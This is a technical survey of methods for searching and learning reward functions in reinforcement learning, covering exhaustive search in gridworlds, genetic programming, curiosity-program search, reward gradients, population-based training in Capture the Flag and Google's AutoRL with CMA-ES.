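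Singh and colleagues describe the figures after the ± in their results as standard deviations, but they are probably standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in the average. The average for the objective-based reward is given as 1.086 ± 0.037, and a whole-number count with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.28. If the figures are standard errors, the ± 13.7 given for the best reward implies a standard deviation of about 190 worms between individual lives, around an average of 409, so some agents must have done far worse than average. Slow starts could explain both this spread and the higher rate in the longer runs.

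### The price of a complete list

In Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, Singh and colleagues scored each reward at its best learning rate and rate of random actions. This makes the comparison fairer, since a reward cannot rank first merely by suiting one learning rate. It also multiplies the computing needed, so that trying three values of each setting, for example, would raise 200 lives per reward to 1,800. This was feasible only because each life was short and simple to simulate.

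Even these lists were far from complete. If the 54,000 rewards in Boxes are all the combinations of a fixed set of values for each of the seven situations, there were fewer than five values per situation on average. Singh and colleagues chose the values from experience with the same environments. They also kept the list short by making the reward independent of the agent's location. If the reward could take any of five values on each of the 36 squares, there would be about 10²⁵ possible rewards.

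People had also done much of the design before the search began. In the foraging task, Singh and colleagues reasoned that rewarding neglected actions would produce systematic exploration, so they added a term for it. The search found how much weight to give that term. In Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, they made the reward depend on thirst and on the state of the boxes, which the agent must deal with before it can eat.

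Testing a whole list of rewards reveals the failures as well as the winner. A search that stopped at the first good reward could not have shown that all the rewards that scored above the objective-based ones penalised thirst, or that the useful range of penalties was narrow. This pattern is also better evidence than the winner's score, which is the highest of 3,240 noisy averages and so is probably partly due to luck. Luck wouldn't give all the successful rewards the same feature. Singh and colleagues also report that the differences between types of reward were highly significant, with p-values below 10⁻⁵. The exact winning numbers are less certain, and the experiments didn't test them on layouts outside the six or twelve used to choose them.

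Testing every reward function is much less informative about whether a search would work in a space too large to test completely. A search in a larger space has to use earlier results to decide what to try next, which a program that tests every candidate never has to do. The narrow peak in Hungry-Thirsty is a reason for caution, because a search that tried thirst penalties only at intervals of 0.1 would have missed the peak at 0.04. In 2009, Singh and colleagues wrote that the space of rewards has structure, which they would exploit in future work to save computing. The foraging search did this to some extent, but it had only a circle to explore. Researchers soon used Hungry-Thirsty to test whether evolutionary search could find good rewards without trying them all.

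## Evolving reward programs

Evolutionary search starts with random candidates, keeps the better ones, and makes new candidates by altering and combining them.

Researchers had evolved rewards well before the gridworld experiments, though often to study animals rather than to build better agents. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that each inherited a rule for judging how good their situation was. The creatures learned to repeat actions that raised this judgement, and those with useful rules lived long enough to pass them on. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, also evolved inborn "motivation systems", arguing that learning helps an animal only if it has some innate way to evaluate its actions. In 2008, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya evolved intrinsic rewards for small robots, such as a reward for seeing a battery pack. As Singh and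 colleagues describe it, the intrinsic reward set the goal of learning, and the designer's rewards acted as constraints. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, evolved potential-based shaping rewards together with settings of the learning algorithm. They tested the method on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and then on a real robot that collects objects.

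### How genetic programming works

Genetic programming is evolutionary search in which the candidates are small computer programs. Spector (2001), in *Automatic Programming of Agents by Genetic Programming*, lays out the general cycle. Applied to rewards, it runs like this:

1. The search creates a population of random programs. Each program takes in facts about the agent's situation, such as whether it is hungry, and outputs a number, which is the reward.
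2. The search runs the inner loop for each program and scores the resulting agents on the objective.
3. If a program scores well enough, or time has run out, the search stops and returns the best program so far.
4. Otherwise, the search selects parents, favouring programs with high scores. A common method is to draw a few programs at random and take the best of them.
5. The search makes a new population from the parents. Crossover combines pieces of two parents, and mutation makes a small random change to one program. The cycle then returns to step 2.

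Each pass through the cycle is a generation. A generation of 100 programs takes at least 100 training runs.

The rewards in the best-known experiments are programs in a language called Push. Push has almost no syntax, as Spector, in *Genetic Programming with Push*, explains, and its instructions pass data to each other through stacks. A stack is a pile of values. Numbers and inputs go on top of the pile, and an instruction such as × takes the top two values and puts back their product. Here is a made-up example, in which "hungry" and "thirsty" are 1 if true and 0 if false:

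| | Program | Reward it gives |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | hungry, −0.05, × | −0.05 if hungry, otherwise 0 |
| Second parent | 0.5, thirsty, −0.04, ×, + | 0.46 if thirsty, otherwise 0.5 |
| After crossover | hungry, −0.05, ×, thirsty, −0.04, ×, + | −0.05 for hunger plus −0.04 for thirst |
| After mutation | hungry, −0.01, ×, thirsty, −0.04, ×, + | −0.01 for hunger plus −0.04 for thirst |

Crossover replaces the 0.5 in the second parent with the entire first parent, and mutation then changes one number. Under the resulting reward, a hungry agent loses 0.05 per step when thirsty and 0.01 when not thirsty, the same as under the best of the 3,240 rewards on the Hungry-Thirsty list.

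In Push, an instruction does nothing if the stack holds too few values for it. Almost any sequence of instructions therefore runs, so the search can cut and join programs at random points without producing errors. The only way to tell whether the resulting program is a good reward function is to train an agent with it.

### Evolution in Hungry-Thirsty

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) tried this on Hungry-Thirsty, the grid in which the agent has to drink before it can eat. The search used PushGP, which evolves Push programs, and scored each program by how much its agents ate across a range of food and water layouts.

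At first the programs had two inputs, hunger and thirst, the same two that the listed rewards used. Agents ate more over their lives with the best evolved program than with the best reward on the list. Niekum attributes this to evolution's ability to fine-tune values, while the list contained only certain ones. This is plausible because the useful range of thirst penalties was narrow. However, the evolved program also had the advantage of being selected with Niekum's own agents, while the listed reward came from someone else's experiment. The best reward depends on the agent, so even a small difference in settings could account for some of the gain.

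Niekum then gave the programs two more inputs, the agent's horizontal and vertical position. A reward function with a separate number for every combination of position, hunger and thirst would have 144 entries instead of four. Short programs can express only a tiny fraction of such reward functions, mostly those with a simple pattern, which probably explains why the search is feasible. The search with four inputs lagged behind the search with two until about the tenth generation, then overtook it and finished with a slightly better reward.

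The food and water move from one life to the next but are always in corners, so a program could use position to make corners more attractive than the middle of a room. This is only a guess at how position helps, because Niekum doesn't print the winning program.

The next test added "distractors", which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4, unrelated to the task. Niekum ran one search with two distractors and another with four. A program that uses a distractor rewards its agent partly at random, which makes learning harder, so it should score worse and leave fewer descendants. The distractors slowed evolution relatively little, and Niekum concludes that the method may also work well on larger problems with many variables.

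This is encouraging, but the distractors are an easy kind of irrelevant input because they are pure noise, so following them never helps. Many of a robot's inputs help for a while and then mislead. Speed, for example, goes with progress until the robot starts hitting things. There are also only four distractors, far fewer than the readings from a laser scanner. They enlarge the set of possible programs but don't lengthen each trial, because the agents still live in a grid of 36 squares. The test therefore doesn't show whether evolution is practical when one training run takes hours.

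The amount of computing is hard to judge even for the small grid, because Niekum's paper does not give the population size, the total number of generations or the number of training runs per program. These figures matter because Niekum presents evolution as a more efficient alternative to testing a whole list. If each generation had 300 programs, for instance, then by the eleventh generation evolution would have tested as many rewards as the list contained, and that is about when the search with four inputs moved ahead. The experiment shows that evolution can find good rewards in a set too large to list, but not that evolution needs fewer trials than testing a list when both are possible.

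### Changing worlds and short lives

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) named three cases in which such a search is worthwhile, namely when agents face a range of environments, when the environment changes during an agent's life, and when agents' lives are short. William Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, writes in an entry on this work that the improvement in a fixed world was statistically significant but seemed slight. It was larger when the world changed or the agents were short-lived. He also notes that the programs handled only decimal numbers, which made them much like ordinary formulas despite the more powerful language they were written in.

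The theory of optimal rewards predicts this pattern. In Hungry-Thirsty, a better reward mostly saves the agent time. A saving of 5,000 steps, for example, would be about 7% of a 75,000-step life but half of a 10,000-step life. If the food and water move every 10,000 steps, the agent has to relearn the route after each move, and the better reward can help each time.

For a designer, the slight gain in fixed worlds is the more important finding. Someone who needs one agent for one unchanging task can often train it longer under the plain objective, and a single long run usually takes much less computing than hundreds of short ones. Longer training is not an option if the world changes before the agent has caught up, and it helps little if the agent never finds the food or has a permanent limitation, such as the foraging agent's wrong model.

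### Evolved rewards since 2024

Some researchers still evolve reward functions without language models, even though these models can now write them. In the master's thesis *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, Gulčíková (2025) used genetic programming to evolve formulas for an extra reward in CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Four numbers describe CartPole's state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. That is as many inputs as Niekum's larger search had, without the distractors.

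In the thesis, Gulčíková scored each formula on the agent's final performance, how smoothly it learned, and how seldom it forgot what it had learned. In some cases, agents with an evolved reward learned up to 15 times as fast as agents without one. Gulčíková deliberately used a sparse version of the task, which leaves more room for improvement than the usual version, where the agent gets a reward for every step it keeps the pole up. The evolved rewards still worked when Gulčíková changed the physics of the cart and pole, with no further tuning of the agent.

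Gulčíková used randomly generated formulas as a control. These also improved learning somewhat, so part of the benefit comes from having any frequent reward, rather than from evolution. Evolved formulas outperformed the random ones mainly with proximal policy optimization, and less clearly with deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. Gulčíková suggests that harder tasks might separate the two methods more clearly, and leaves tests on simulated robot bodies to future work.

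Two other projects have no objective set by a designer. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates agents that live longer and have more children if they keep their energy up. Each child inherits its parent's reward function with small mutations and learns from it throughout its life. Positive rewards for food evolved because agents with such rewards left more descendants.

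Bailey (2024), in *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, built an ecosystem on a surface 20 metres square, where creatures eat, trade and reproduce. Each creature inherits its reward weights from its mother, adjusts them based on its own experience, and passes on the adjusted weights. The population learned to give up a harmful behaviour that its initial rewards encouraged. Bailey says ten seconds is about 5% of a creature's maximum lifetime, so that lifetime is around 200 seconds, or 10,000 simulator steps, which is about as long as the Boxes agents lived.

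All the agents in such a population live at the same time, so candidates don't need separate rounds of training. This saves some of the computing that the two-loop search needs, but the designer no longer controls the result directly. Rewards spread if they help agents survive. A designer with another goal has to arrange the world so that behavior serving that goal also helps agents survive.

### Searching for curiosity programs

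The largest of these searches, described in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), still represented rewards as programs but did not use crossover or mutation. Its goal was to find a reward for exploring that would work in many environments. The agent learns with proximal policy optimization. A "curiosity" program computes an intrinsic reward at each step, and a second, smaller program combines it with the reward from the task.

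They built a language from parts already used to design such rewards, including neural networks that learn while the agent is acting, memories of recent inputs, nearest-neighbour lookups, and simple operations such as addition and distance. The language can express several published methods. One of them, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy its output. The reward is the difference between the two outputs. In a familiar state the copy is accurate and the reward is small, so the agent is drawn to states it hasn't seen much.

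The parts of a program work on the state and action of any given environment, rather than on anything specific like food or thirst. The program builds a network suited to images if the state is an image, or to lists if the state is a list of joint angles. The same program can therefore run in a gridworld or on a simulated robot.

Even with a limit of seven parts, the language allows a very large number of programs. Alet and colleagues estimated that testing tens of thousands of them in the most demanding environments would take decades of computing on one graphics processor (GPU). They reduced this in several ways:

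- **Removing useless programs before training.** They fed pairs of programs the same made-up data for a few dozen steps and dropped duplicates, which gave identical outputs. They also dropped programs whose networks could reach their learning target while ignoring the data. About 52,000 programs remained.
- **Starting with a cheap environment.** The first round took place in a gridworld that the agent sees as an image, with lives of only 2,500 steps. The objective was the number of different squares the agent visited.
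- **Testing promising programs first.** A simple statistical model predicted each program's score from how often it used each part, by averaging the scores of the ten most similar programs tested so far. The search picked the program with the best prediction 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
- **Stopping early.** After every episode, the search compared the program's average score with that of the best 625 programs at the same stage, and ended the test if it was clearly lower.

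The statistical model was only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.54 between predicted and actual scores. Still, based on earlier results, Alet and colleagues expected to find 88% of the top 1% of programs after testing half of the set, compared with 50% if they tested in random order. They stopped after testing 26,000 programs. The search took 10 hours on 32 GPUs (about 13 GPU-days), or roughly 44 seconds of GPU time per program.

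Only about 0.5% to 1% of the programs were clearly better than the rest. The best one, which Alet and colleagues call FAST, has just five parts. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the state that the action led to. It then gives a large reward if the network's predictions for the states before and after a move differ. The network learns to imitate the agent, so the agent gets the most reward by moving between places where it tends to act differently. Thirteen of the best sixteen programs were variants of this idea. As far as Alet and colleagues know, nobody had proposed it before, perhaps because it looked too simple to work. The other three were variants of a program so complicated that the researchers struggled to understand it.

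They found the combining program separately, by testing 2,500 candidates in lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. If i is the intrinsic reward, r the reward from the task, t the current step and T the length of the agent's life, then for small values of i the best combination is roughly:

reward = (1 − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r

A young agent thus learns almost entirely from curiosity, and an old one almost entirely from the task.

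Alet and colleagues then ran the 2,000 best gridworld programs in lunar lander and in acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. Lives in these tasks last 37,500 and 50,000 steps. Of the programs that had done significantly well in the gridworld, more than 90% also did well in each of the new tasks. Finally, they tested the best sixteen on two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper", with 500,000 steps per life:

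| Rewards for exploring | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random rewards | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs from the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Three published methods | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The ranges show one standard deviation around each group's average score. The programs from the search clearly outperform the constant and random rewards, and Alet and colleagues describe them as statistically equivalent to the published methods. This comparison is weak because each program had only two runs, and the published methods' midpoint is higher for both bodies. The table also has no row for the plain objective. Even the agents with a constant curiosity reward of zero received the task reward multiplied by t/T, so they had almost nothing to learn from early in life.

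It is still remarkable that a test on a small grid could pick out programs that work on a walking body with different senses and actions. This suggests that a large set of candidates is manageable if most of the testing can be done in an environment that needs little computing. If Alet and colleagues had tested the same 26,000 programs on the ant, with lives 200 times as long, the search would have taken about seven GPU-years, even if each step took no more computing than in the gridworld.

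Evolving the programs might not have reduced this by much. Alet and colleagues point out that adding or removing a single part can completely change what a program does, so programs evolved from a good one may well be bad. The modest success of their predictions shows that similar programs have somewhat similar scores, but Alet and colleagues didn't compare their search with an evolutionary one.

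The approach also relies on exploration being useful in nearly every task. A program that gets an agent to visit many squares can help an ant try many movements, because the reward doesn't depend on the details of either task. But a reward that has to balance speed against collisions for one particular robot is specific to that task, and there may be no small, quick environment in which to test it first.

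## Adjusting the reward while the agent is still learning

Most of the searches described so far train new agents for every candidate reward and then keep only the agents' scores. Other methods keep one agent, or one group of agents, and change the reward during training. If the reward has adjustable weights, these methods can use calculus to work out which way to move each one.

### The gradient of a reward

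A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. For a reward function, each slope estimates how much better the agent would do on the objective if one reward weight were slightly higher. The weight has no direct effect on the objective. It changes what the agent learns, which changes what the agent does, which changes the objective. The chain rule multiplies the effects together:

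dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

Here η is a reward weight, θ′ is a number that controls the policy after a learning update, and J is the agent's score on the objective.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction with food to the right. A single number, θ, sets its chance of going right, and at θ = 0 that chance is one half. J is the chance of reaching the food. The reward for going right is η, which is 0 for now. The agent goes right, and a policy-gradient algorithm, which makes rewarded actions more likely, updates the policy:

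θ′ = θ + 0.1 × η × 0.5

The 0.1 is the learning rate, and the 0.5 measures how strongly θ affects the action the agent took. The slope follows in three steps:

1. Raising η by 1 would raise θ′ by 0.05.
2. Near θ = 0, the chance of going right rises by 0.25 per unit of θ′.
3. The slope of the objective is therefore 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. It is positive, so η should go up.

The same principle applies to a real agent, although it has thousands of θs and the program has to estimate the objective's slope from experience. One calculation gives the slopes for all the reward weights, whereas a search that uses only final scores has to try different weights to find which ones matter.

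Gradient methods require every step from the reward to the agent's behavior to change smoothly. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value doesn't meet this requirement, because a tiny change in the reward usually leaves its choice the same but occasionally switches it to a different action. The methods therefore use agents that choose actions at random, with probabilities that shift gradually as the values change.

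### One life at a time, then one step at a time

In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) used an agent that learned with SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning. After each agent's life, the program worked backwards from the last step to the first, calculating how each reward had affected later table entries, later choices and the final score. It then adjusted the reward function and started a new agent. This method still needs one life to test each reward function, but each life gives a direction for improvement as well as a score.

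In Hungry-Thirsty, the method started from random negative rewards and ran for more than 100 rounds, which took minutes. The resulting reward was almost as good as the best of the 3,240 listed rewards. In Boxes, the method took 30 lives, while the exhaustive search took more than ten million. Agents with the method's reward ate 13,833 meals in testing, compared with 13,374 for the best reward from the exhaustive list and 11,847 for a simple hand-written one.

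The lead of 3% is too small to show that the gradient found a better reward, but finding a comparable one in only 30 lives is a very large saving. However, agents with this reward learned quickly in some layouts and hardly at all in others, so they ate faster than their rivals early in life and more slowly later. Dabney and Barto attribute this to the objective, total meals in a life, which favours a fast start. They also found that gradients tended to shrink towards zero or grow extremely large over long lives, and that a life without a meal gives no gradient. In Hungry-Thirsty, the program changed the reward at random after such a life.

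Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward after every step of a single life. Their agent is a planner that looks a few steps ahead, and its reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how long ago it last visited a square. The planner scores an action by adding up the discounted rewards along the best route it finds. The slope of that score with respect to one weight is the discounted sum of the matching feature along the same route. If the feature is 0.5 on the first square and 0.9 on the next, and the discount factor is 0.95, the slope is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 1.36. The program can calculate the slopes while it plans, and the work is proportional to the number of weights.

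It also keeps a fading record, z, of the weight changes that would have made the agent's recent actions more likely. After each step it updates the weights:

weights ← weights + α × (objective reward just received) × z

When the agent eats a worm, the weights move in a direction that makes the actions leading up to the meal more likely.

Sorg and colleagues tested this in the foraging grid, comparing each agent with one whose reward stayed fixed at the plain objective. They first let the agent see the worm from anywhere. A planner that looked six steps ahead gained nothing, as the theory of limited agents predicts, because food was never more than six steps away. The shallower planners all improved within 5,000 steps. With a separate reward for every combination of situation and action, they approached the best possible rate of eating. When the reward used a few recency weights instead, planners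 that looked three to five steps ahead approached that rate faster, but shallower ones fell short of it.

In another test, the planner had a wrong model with no walls between the corridors. The large reward table still made up for the error, but learning took more than ten times as long, and agents that planned deeper learned more slowly. The agent that learned fastest had a planning depth of 0, so it ignored the model and picked actions straight from the reward table. At that depth, the reward function is in effect a policy. So when the model is bad enough, learning a policy directly can be quicker than learning a reward that corrects the planner.

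The method also has a proof that the weights converge, typically to a local optimum, if the model is fixed and the learning rate shrinks over time. The proof doesn't strictly cover the experiments, because they used a constant learning rate and, in two of the three gridworld tests, the agent was still learning its model. Sorg and colleagues chose the best learning rate and rate of fading for each planning depth from a wide range of values. Finding suitable settings therefore takes many lives, and only then can the method adjust the reward within a single life.

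### Neural networks and Atari games

These rewards were tables or short lists of hand-made features. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) replaced them with a neural network that takes the last four screens of an Atari game as input and outputs a bonus for each action. The agent is again a planner, which uses the game emulator as its model and samples 100 possible futures, each 100 frames long, before each move. Its reward is the change in game score plus the bonus. The original gradient estimates were so noisy that the network's weights diverged, so Guo and colleagues switched to a version that subtracts the average reward.

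Training lasted for at most 5,000 games or 1 million steps. The bonus significantly improved the planner's score in 18 of 25 games, more than tenfold in four of them. It also raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues therefore ran two planners without a bonus that took slightly longer than that, one looking twice as far ahead and the other sampling twice as many futures. Here are the average scores for five of the games:

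| Game | Plain planner | With learned bonus | Better of the two larger planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 |

The bonus did better than both larger planners in 15 of the 25 games, which is a fairer summary than 18. In Q*Bert, when the character steps off the edge of the pyramid, the score stays the same during the long fall, and the planner often fails to connect the step with the lost life. The learned bonus helps by penalising the step itself.

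Like the Othello comparison, this one leaves out the time spent on training. A million training decisions at 300 milliseconds each take about 83 hours, not counting the gradient calculations. That time is worth spending if the bonus will then be used for a large amount of Q*Bert play.

In a planner, a new reward changes behaviour as soon as the agent plans again. In an agent that learns its policy, the reward acts only through the updates to the policy network, as at the junction. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out the gradient for this case. Their program repeats a short cycle:

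1. The agent plays for a while with its current policy.
2. The policy network takes one learning step towards a higher total of game score and learned bonus.
3. The program calculates how that step would have differed under a slightly different bonus.
4. It estimates whether the difference would have raised the game score alone, and adjusts the bonus network accordingly.

The estimate in step 4 reuses the play from step 1, with a correction for how the policy has changed since then, so the method needs no extra environment steps. But it needs a second pair of networks about as large as the agent's own, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how much this slows training.

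On 15 Atari games, with 50 million steps per run, agents with the learned bonus outperformed ordinary ones in every game, and by more than 10% in nine. But for each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of one new setting and four of another and reported the best result, while the ordinary agents used only the standard settings (five runs each). If they tried all 24 combinations, the best result could be partly due to luck, and the search took 24 times as many steps as running the ordinary agents.

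Their test on five simulated bodies is more convincing because it used the same settings throughout. To make the task harder, they gave the agents the ordinary reward only once every 20 steps. Over 1 million steps, the learned bonus significantly improved performance on four of the bodies and worsened it on the fifth, the ant. On three of the five, agents trained on the learned bonus alone did about as well as those that also received the ordinary reward, so the network had evidently learned a good deal about what the objective required.

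### Rewards learned over many lives

A year later, some of the same researchers criticised this method as short-sighted. It learns a reward for one agent in one task, using only the score within an episode (one attempt at the task), so it penalises exploration that helps only in later episodes. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) returned to the original idea of judging a reward by how well new, untrained agents score over their whole lives. Their reward function is a neural network with a memory of everything that has happened to the agent so far.

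An exact gradient would have to follow thousands of policy updates, so the program follows only five and uses another network to estimate how much the agent will earn in the rest of its life. It runs 64 lives in parallel and adjusts the reward 200,000 times. These settings imply about 250 million environment steps for the smallest tasks and a billion for the largest. The smallest tasks take place in a single room of 25 squares. Learning their rewards took about five times as many steps as training one of the Atari agents, but each step is much simpler to simulate.

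In one of these tasks, the room contains objects A, B and C. B is always bad, while the values of A and C change from life to life. The learned reward leads a new agent to try A and C in its first episodes, then return to whichever was better, which is close to the best possible strategy. In another version, A and C swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward starts to penalise the agent's current habit, so the habit is weaker when the values change.

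These agents easily outperformed agents that learned from the task's own reward, but the ordinary agents had no knowledge from earlier lives. RL², which carries a trained policy with a memory from life to life, is a fairer comparison. It did better than the learned reward, which is unsurprising because an agent that starts with a trained policy already knows how to move around. However, the learned reward transferred better to changed agents. It still worked when Zheng and colleagues swapped the agent's left and right and its up and down, added diagonal moves, or replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning, whereas the transferred policies did poorly with swapped controls. This is some of the best evidence that a reward can transfer to new agents, though the experiments used only small grids, and training took hundreds of thousands of lives in the smallest grid.

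### Capture the Flag

Evolution, like gradients, can change a reward during training. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) evolved the rewards of 30 agents while the agents learned to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag home, on maps that change from game to game. The agents see only the screen and their game points.

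The objective is to win, but a game lasts 4,500 steps and produces one result. Agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own reward weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or getting tagged. The weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10. People had already decided which events were good or bad, and the search could change only the sizes.

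The method is called population-based training:

1. All 30 agents learn in parallel, playing with and against others of similar skill.
2. Every so often, the program compares an agent with another from the population and estimates from their ratings which would win, with a win probability of 70% as the threshold for acting.
3. The losing agent takes over the other's neural network, reward weights and learning settings, such as its learning rate.
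4. Each of the copied weights and most of the settings have a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down.
5. The new copy plays 1,000 games before the program may change it again.

Adjusting the reward during training makes it possible to test a new weight without training an agent from scratch. Each agent played about 450,000 games, or 2 billion steps, which is more than four years of continuous play. The whole population played about 60 billion steps, with 1,920 processes running games in parallel. If each candidate reward had needed a separate full run, as in Google's AutoRL, the same number of steps would have tested only 30 rewards. Adjusting rewards during training allowed up to about 450 rounds of changes per agent.

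In *Capture the Flag*, a pair of the finished agents from Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. Even with a reaction delay of about a quarter of a second, a later version lost to strong players only 21% of the time.

It is harder to tell how much the evolved rewards contributed. The best-known comparison is with an agent that learned from Quake's standard points and levelled off below strong human players. But that agent also trained only against copies of itself and had a simpler network. A cleaner test keeps the population and the simpler network and changes only the reward. Jaderberg and colleagues give numbers for this in a variant without opponents, which these agents had not trained on:

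| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Standard points, playing only against itself | 9 |
| Standard points, population of 30 | 14 |
| Evolved reward weights, population of 30 | 23 |
| The same, with the more advanced network | 37 |

Replacing the evolved weights with the standard points reduces the score from 23 to 14, but evolution may not account for the whole difference. The standard points give nothing for seven of the 13 events, including getting tagged and letting the opponents capture a flag, while the evolved rewards started with a penalty for both. Some of the gain could come from having more events in the reward. The experiments didn't test this with a population whose weights stayed at their random starting values.

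The reward weights changed sensibly during training, following a schedule that a search for one fixed reward could not have found. Early on, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for opponents capturing the flag doubled.

### What a shared run gives up

Saving computing in these ways restricts the kinds of reward a designer can use. A gradient requires a reward with continuous weights and an agent whose learning or planning can be differentiated, so it can't be used to decide whether to insert an instruction into a Push program. Population-based training works with any learning algorithm, but it needs enough machines to train a whole population at once.

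Both approaches also tend to favour rewards that help soon. In the grid with worms and fish, for example, an agent eats fewer worms while it is learning to fish. A method that measures results only one policy update ahead would register just the lost worms and adjust the reward to discourage fishing. Estimating how well the agent will do over the rest of its life reduces this problem if the estimate is good. Jaderberg and colleagues list greediness among the limitations of population-based training, since an agent may be overwritten before its new reward has had time to help.

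The effect of the reward is also difficult to separate from the effects of everything else that changes. In Capture the Flag, reward weights spread together with the networks and learning settings of the agents that use them, so a poor weight can spread because it belongs to an agent that plays well for other reasons. The final weights also suit agents that already know how to play. A new agent might need the early emphasis on picking up flags, and the published comparisons include no new agents trained from the start under the final weights. These problems don't matter to a designer who just wants a strong agent, but they matter a lot to one who wants to reuse the reward function. Separate full runs show much more clearly how well a reward function works.

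Researchers have continued to develop learned rewards. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), for example, builds on the work of Sorg, Zheng and Jaderberg, and trains the intrinsic reward to stay close to the motivation behind the task's own reward. But the most ambitious recent work with this kind of gradient learns more than a reward. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team used the gradient to learn an agent's entire update rule from a population of agents in many environments. The team included Junhyuk Oh, Satinder Singh and David Silver, who had all worked on the many-lives experiments. The learned rule outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari games. Learning a reward function is a narrower version of the same problem, because the reward is one of the things that determine each update.

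## Google's AutoRL: a thousand training runs for robot navigation

In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End to End* (2018), Chiang, Faust and colleagues in a Google robotics group trained 1,000 simulated robots from scratch, each with different reward weights, and kept the weights that produced the most successful robot. Each full training run takes half a day. They first called the method Shaped-DDPG. The 2019 journal version renamed it AutoRL and compared it with a different set of other methods, which changes how large the benefit looks.

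### The robot, its tasks and its rewards

The simulated robot is a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres that drives on two wheels. Five times a second it receives 64 distance readings from a laser scanner that covers 220 degrees, so it can't see behind itself. It then chooses how fast to turn and how fast to drive, either forward at up to 1 metre per second or slowly in reverse. Chiang and colleagues added random errors to the readings, the movements and the robot's estimate of its own position, because a real robot has errors in all three.

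The robot has two tasks. In the point-to-point task, it has to reach a nearby goal, which may be around a corner but not at the far end of a maze of corridors. The objective is whether it gets within 0.5 metres of the goal, so its average score is its success rate. In the path-following task, a conventional route planner supplies a list of waypoints, and the objective is the share of them that the robot reaches in order.

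The reward for reaching a point is the six-term weighted sum described earlier, and the one for following a path has four similar terms:

| Term | Reaching a point | Following a path |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 on every step | 1 on every step |
| Distance | Minus the distance to the goal | Distance to the next waypoint |
| Collision | 1 on hitting something | 1 on hitting something |
| Clearance | Distance to the nearest obstacle | 1 when too close to an obstacle |
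| Turning | Minus the turning speed | – |
| Arrival | 1 at the goal | – |

A negative weight turns a term into a penalty.

Path following also needed two settings besides the reward weights, the distance between waypoints and how close the robot must come to a waypoint to count as reaching it. Chiang and colleagues found that agents were very sensitive to both, and learned to follow paths well only after the search could adjust them too. They suggest that the search found distances the robot could realistically manage with its noisy sensors.

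The reward may add to the sensitivity. Suppose the waypoints are a metre apart and count as reached at 0.3 metres. A robot that stops 0.31 metres short of one has a small distance penalty. If it moves slightly forward, the penalty is then based on the next waypoint, about 1.3 metres away, and quadruples. Depending on the weights, the robot could earn more reward by waiting just outside the 0.3-metre radius. Placing the waypoints closer together makes the jump smaller.

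### How CMA-ES chooses the next weights

The first 100 agents received random weights. After that, Chiang and colleagues used a method called CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It is an evolutionary search for lists of numbers, with no programs to cut and join. Each set of six weights is a point in a six-dimensional space, and CMA-ES keeps a cloud of probability over that space, densest at the centre. It draws candidates with the formula

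candidate = m + σ × N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the cloud and σ its overall size. N(0, C) is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution, and the matrix C sets the cloud's shape, which may be round or stretched in any direction. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes the cycle, which for reward weights works like this:

1. The program draws a batch of candidates from the cloud.
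2. It trains an agent under each one and ranks the candidates by the agents' scores on the objective.
3. It moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half of the batch.
4. It stretches the cloud in the directions where the better candidates lay. If they tended to combine a large arrival reward with a large collision penalty, for example, the next batch will contain more such combinations.
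5. It makes the cloud larger if the centre's recent moves have pointed the same way, and smaller if they have cancelled out.

With Hansen's default settings, a search over six weights tests candidates in batches of nine. The best four determine the new centre, with shares of 49%, 28%, 16% and 7%. If those four had arrival rewards of 60, 50, 70 and 40, the new centre's arrival reward would be about 57.

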